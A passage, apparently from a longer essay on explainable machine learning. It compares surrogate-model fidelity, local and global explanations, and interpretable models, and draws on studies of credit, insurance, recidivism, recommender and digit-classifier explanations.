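| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Default of credit card clients | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The local trees matched the model better than the global trees did on four of the five datasets, which is expected if the model is simpler near a single case than overall. But the local trees only had to match the model near the explained case, so the two columns report fidelity on different inputs. On the income data, allowing five successive splits raised the global tree's fidelity from 92.1 to 94.8 percent but lengthened the average rule from about three to about four conditions.

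An analyst can learn more by calculating fidelity separately for each leaf, or rule, of the tree. The tool that State and colleagues built can withhold an explanation if the leaf's fidelity is too low. When they required at least 95 percent on the income data, the tree with three splits gave a rule for only 70 of the 100 test cases. Those rules agreed with the model on 97.9 percent of the inputs they covered. On average they covered 69 percent of all inputs, compared with 17 percent for anchors at the same threshold. Part of that advantage comes from leaving out the difficult cases, for which anchors still produced a rule. A neglected group can still go unnoticed if its members are spread across several leaves.

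In a user study with experts in law and criminal justice, Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading summaries can raise trust in a model that people would otherwise reject.

### Matching the model without matching its accuracy

Even a surrogate with high fidelity may lose what makes the complex model worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines linear surrogates of neural networks and defines the linearity score as the $R^2$ between a network's outputs and those of its best linear surrogate. The age model has a linearity score of zero because its best-fitting line is flat.

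On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a linearity score of 0.92, which suggests that the network was close to linear. But when Eshbaugh compared predictions with the actual costs, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.87, a linear regression fitted directly to the costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had only 0.67. Someone who read the surrogate's coefficients to learn why the network predicts costs well would be studying a formula that predicts them worse than the linear regression does.

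Part of this result is unavoidable, because ordinary regression finds the line that best fits the costs in the data used for fitting. No linear surrogate can fit those data better, so none could keep the network's advantage, however closely it matched the network.

The size of the gap is harder to accept. Let $y$ be the actual cost and $e(x)$ the linear function that best fits the network's errors $y-f(x)$. If both lines are best fits on the data used for scoring, then

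$$R^2_{\text{regression}}-R^2_{\text{surrogate}}=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[e(x)^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\;\le\;1-R^2_{\text{network}}$$

The right-hand side is 0.13 and the reported gap is 0.11, so nearly all the network's error would have to be linear. Adding $e(x)$ to its outputs would then raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. Training is unlikely to have left so much error that is this easy to correct, so some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate or split the data.

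A surrogate is meant to describe the network, so predicting cost poorly is not in itself a fault. The poor predictions matter when a user trusts the network because the surrogate has high fidelity, or believes the surrogate shows what the network has learned about the world.

### Surrogates on unfamiliar inputs

A global explanation, like a set-level rule, depends on the inputs used to fit it. At the lender's branch near the university, where customers' ages are evenly spread from 20 to 45, both penalties in the table would select "approve from age 35". This rule matches every decision there, but at a branch with older customers it is wrong about everyone over 55.

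Eshbaugh tested a similar change of inputs with Californian house prices. He trained a network on areas in the middle 80 percent of the income range, then tested the network and its linear surrogate on areas within that range and on areas at the two ends, which he had left out of the training.

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error (RMSE) | Surrogate's error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
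| Middle 80 percent | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10 percent | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10 percent | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At the low end, the surrogate matched the network much less well, although the network remained nearly as accurate as before. At the high end, the linearity score stayed the same, but the network's error rose by almost 80 percent and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. A user who checked only fidelity would have worried about the poorer areas and trusted the network in the richer ones, where it had become much less accurate.

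Researchers who study a model's internal workings face a similar problem when they replace part of the model with something simpler. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the model had to predict the type of each closing bracket. Its second attention layer did this by attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

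Attention compares a vector from the current position (the query) with one from each earlier position (the keys). Friedman and colleagues built simplified versions of a model by taking the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and keeping only the few directions in which they varied most. On bracket patterns from the training data, a version with four dimensions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original model. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, a version with eight dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Anyone who relied on these simplified versions would have underestimated what the model could do.

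Another simplification, which made the model attend only to the best-matching position instead of several, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model was faithful on new patterns, but with deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time.

The same problem appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these models on Java functions, then simplified one attention head (a unit within an attention layer) at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified versions agreed with it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. For one head, agreement on repeated names was 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in an unfamiliar language.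 But Java code with deeper nesting than in training produced no visible gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always reduce agreement.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and loses weaker ones that matter only in unfamiliar cases. Fitting it to more varied data might help, but some features could still be too weak for it to keep. Their models were small and they changed one component at a time, so the experiments don't establish how large the gap would be for a commercial language model. They also did not test surrogate trees. Their results show that a simplification can agree almost perfectly with a model on familiar data and still differ greatly from it elsewhere, even when the model itself handles the new inputs well.

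### A model simple enough to be its own explanation

These failures all arise because the explanation and the model are different functions. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should design models that are interpretable in the first place. She writes that explaining complex models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

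If the lender makes its decisions with the rule "approve from 35 to 55", that rule describes the model for every group and every branch, including future ones. An officer who knows the rule can predict any decision, though not whether the decision is right. However, an interpretable model is only useful if people can read it, and State and colleagues note that decision trees are no longer easy to understand when they grow large.

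The main dispute is about accuracy. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that neural networks and random forests typically outperform interpretable models, so in many situations it is better to use the complex model and explain it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, replies that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative. If so, they don't know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using one.

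The gap in performance between simple and complex models seems to vary from task to task. On the insurance data, the network's $R^2$ was 0.09 higher than that of linear regression. On the income data, State and colleagues report that a tree with three successive splits had an accuracy of 80.2 percent, close to a random forest (80.4 percent) and a neural network (81.4 percent) but 4.9 points below XGBoost (85.1 percent), a method that combines many trees.

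A complex model may be no more accurate than a simple one at predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) fitted a logistic regression with five features to data from Broward County, Florida. Its accuracy was 67.1 percent, comparable to published figures for COMPAS, the commercial system that scores defendants there.

These comparisons don't settle the dispute, because a tree with three splits is not the best possible interpretable model for the income data. But they do illustrate the choice an organisation faces. It could use XGBoost, which is wrong about 14.9 percent of people, with a surrogate explanation that disagrees with the model on 7.9 percent (the two groups may overlap). Or it could use the small tree, which is wrong about 19.8 percent of people but whose explanation is exact. The tree may lead to better decisions if staff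 understand it well enough to catch many of its mistakes, but neither error rate shows whether they would.

### From a global statement to a single case

A reader can also make the reverse of an extrapolation error by applying a true statement about the whole model to a case where it doesn't hold. An applicant might read that being a year older makes no difference to the age model's score, averaged over everyone, and conclude that age played no part in her own refusal, even though age is the only thing the lender considers.

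The regression that Dodge and colleagues built provides a real example. Race had a coefficient of 0.177, small compared with the other features. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of that size can move a probability of 50 percent to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.177}}\approx 54.4\text{ percent}$$

and it moves probabilities further from the middle by less. For most defendants this makes no difference to the prediction. But Dodge and colleagues found 23 cases, out of roughly a thousand, in which changing only the person's race would have reversed it. The model's confidence in these predictions was never above 54 percent, as the calculation implies. "Race has little influence on this model" is a fair description of the whole, yet for those 23 people race was decisive.

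Global statements about a model are easy to misread because they sound as if they apply to everybody, and participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues often read too much into them. A lender could reduce this risk by publishing each feature's average influence together with the number of individual decisions it can reverse.

### Local and global explanations compared

Dodge and colleagues used those cases to test whether local or global explanations are better at revealing unfair predictions. They divided 160 crowd workers among eight conditions, combining four styles of explanation with two versions of the model. One version used the raw data, and the other used data processed to reduce racial bias. Each person rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the six involved defendants with profiles for which race could change the prediction.

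Two of the explanation styles were global. One showed each feature's weight as a row of plus or minus signs, and the other gave the share of past defendants in each category who had reoffended. Of the two local styles, one listed the changes that would have reversed the prediction being explained, and the other reported what had happened to defendants with the same profile.

People rated the race-sensitive predictions as less fair than the others, and the difference was larger with local explanations, though the statistical support for this is modest. Of the four possible pairings of a local with a global style, Dodge and colleagues report one significant difference (p = 0.02) and two marginal ones (both p = 0.07). They had also expected the explanation listing changes that would reverse the prediction to stand out most on the raw data, but found no such effect (p = 0.66). The effect was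 significant (p = 0.03) only after they accounted for whether participants thought it unfair to use race at all.

Local explanations had an obvious advantage in this test because one style could state outright that a different race would have changed the prediction. A third of the cases participants saw were of this kind, whereas a supervisor would need to come across one of the 23 such cases among a thousand. Participants rated the less biased model as fairer overall, but Dodge and colleagues report no evidence that global explanations made this model-wide difference easier to see. People who already trusted machine learning gave higher fairness ratings when they saw global explanations, so the effect of a global explanation may depend partly on what its reader already believed.

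Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) compared local, global and combined explanations in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*. Their system recommended research papers by giving weights to terms. The local explanation showed two to four terms that had led to a paper's selection, and the global one listed the 80 terms with the most weight.

In the first comparison, 30 computer-science researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed of papers on a subject of their choice. Half tried local and global explanations in turn, and the other half had both at once. Participants felt more able to explain how the system should change when they had both than when they had only global (p = 0.015) or only local explanations (p = 0.030). Both differences are self-reported, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

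A second study measured the performance of 30 researchers, who judged which of six recommendations were irrelevant and then predicted how the system would rank three further papers. One of the three was a relevant paper that the system wrongly ranked near the bottom. In a feed on misinformation in social media, for example, the system ranked papers about the coronavirus above those about other misinformation. The list of 80 terms could reveal this gap in coverage, because "covid" had too much weight in it. However, the type of explanation made no significant difference to either score.

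On that feed, people with both explanations did take longer to find irrelevant papers than people with either explanation alone. They also took longer to rank the three papers than people with only the global explanation. Radensky and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, the differences did not appear for the other feed, and a follow-up with time limits did not confirm them.

In the other feed, on educational technology for diverse users, the system recognised ethnic diversity but neglected gender. This fault was harder to see because the system's top terms, such as "cultural", were all reasonable, and a reader could find it only by noticing which terms were missing. A global explanation can therefore include everything important to the model without drawing attention to what the model ignores.

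The study had too few participants for its null results to rule out useful differences. Radensky and colleagues acknowledge that the task was also undemanding, because researchers can often judge a paper from its title. They cite an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which people given both kinds of explanation did best at evaluating agents trained by trial and error.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in classifiers of handwritten digits. The study tested Unsupervised DeepView, which draws a map of a whole dataset, marks where the classifier is certain or uncertain, and shows individual images as examples. Of 196 participants, 96 saw only accuracy figures, and 100 also saw the maps and images.

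All participants first compared two classifiers by their accuracy figures. One scored 99 percent on one measure but 80 percent on the validation data, which suggests that it had memorised its training examples. The other scored 95 and 90 percent on the same measures. Participants trusted the second classifier more, giving it an average rating of 2.37 against 2.95 for the first, on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust. The accuracy figures were therefore enough for them to recognise the better model.

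The group with maps then compared two classifiers with identical accuracy figures and trusted the one with fewer uncertain points more (2.91 against 3.51). But the maps did not make people more satisfied (p = 0.25) or more trusting (p = 0.93) than accuracy figures alone did. On a separate scale of mistrust, the maps did slightly worse. Newen and colleagues call that difference significant, but its p-value is 0.07.

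In the map group, 36 people said they based their trust on the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 said they based it on the individual images. Newen and colleagues take this roughly even split as a reason to offer both the map and the images. But no group saw only the map or only the images, so the study can't show whether the combination is better than either alone.

It is also doubtful that preferring the more certain classifier is calibrated trust. If two classifiers are equally accurate, the one with fewer uncertain points could be making more of its mistakes confidently. A classifier with many of these confident mistakes, or unknown unknowns, would have a reassuring map, and people who read the map as Newen and colleagues expected would trust it most.
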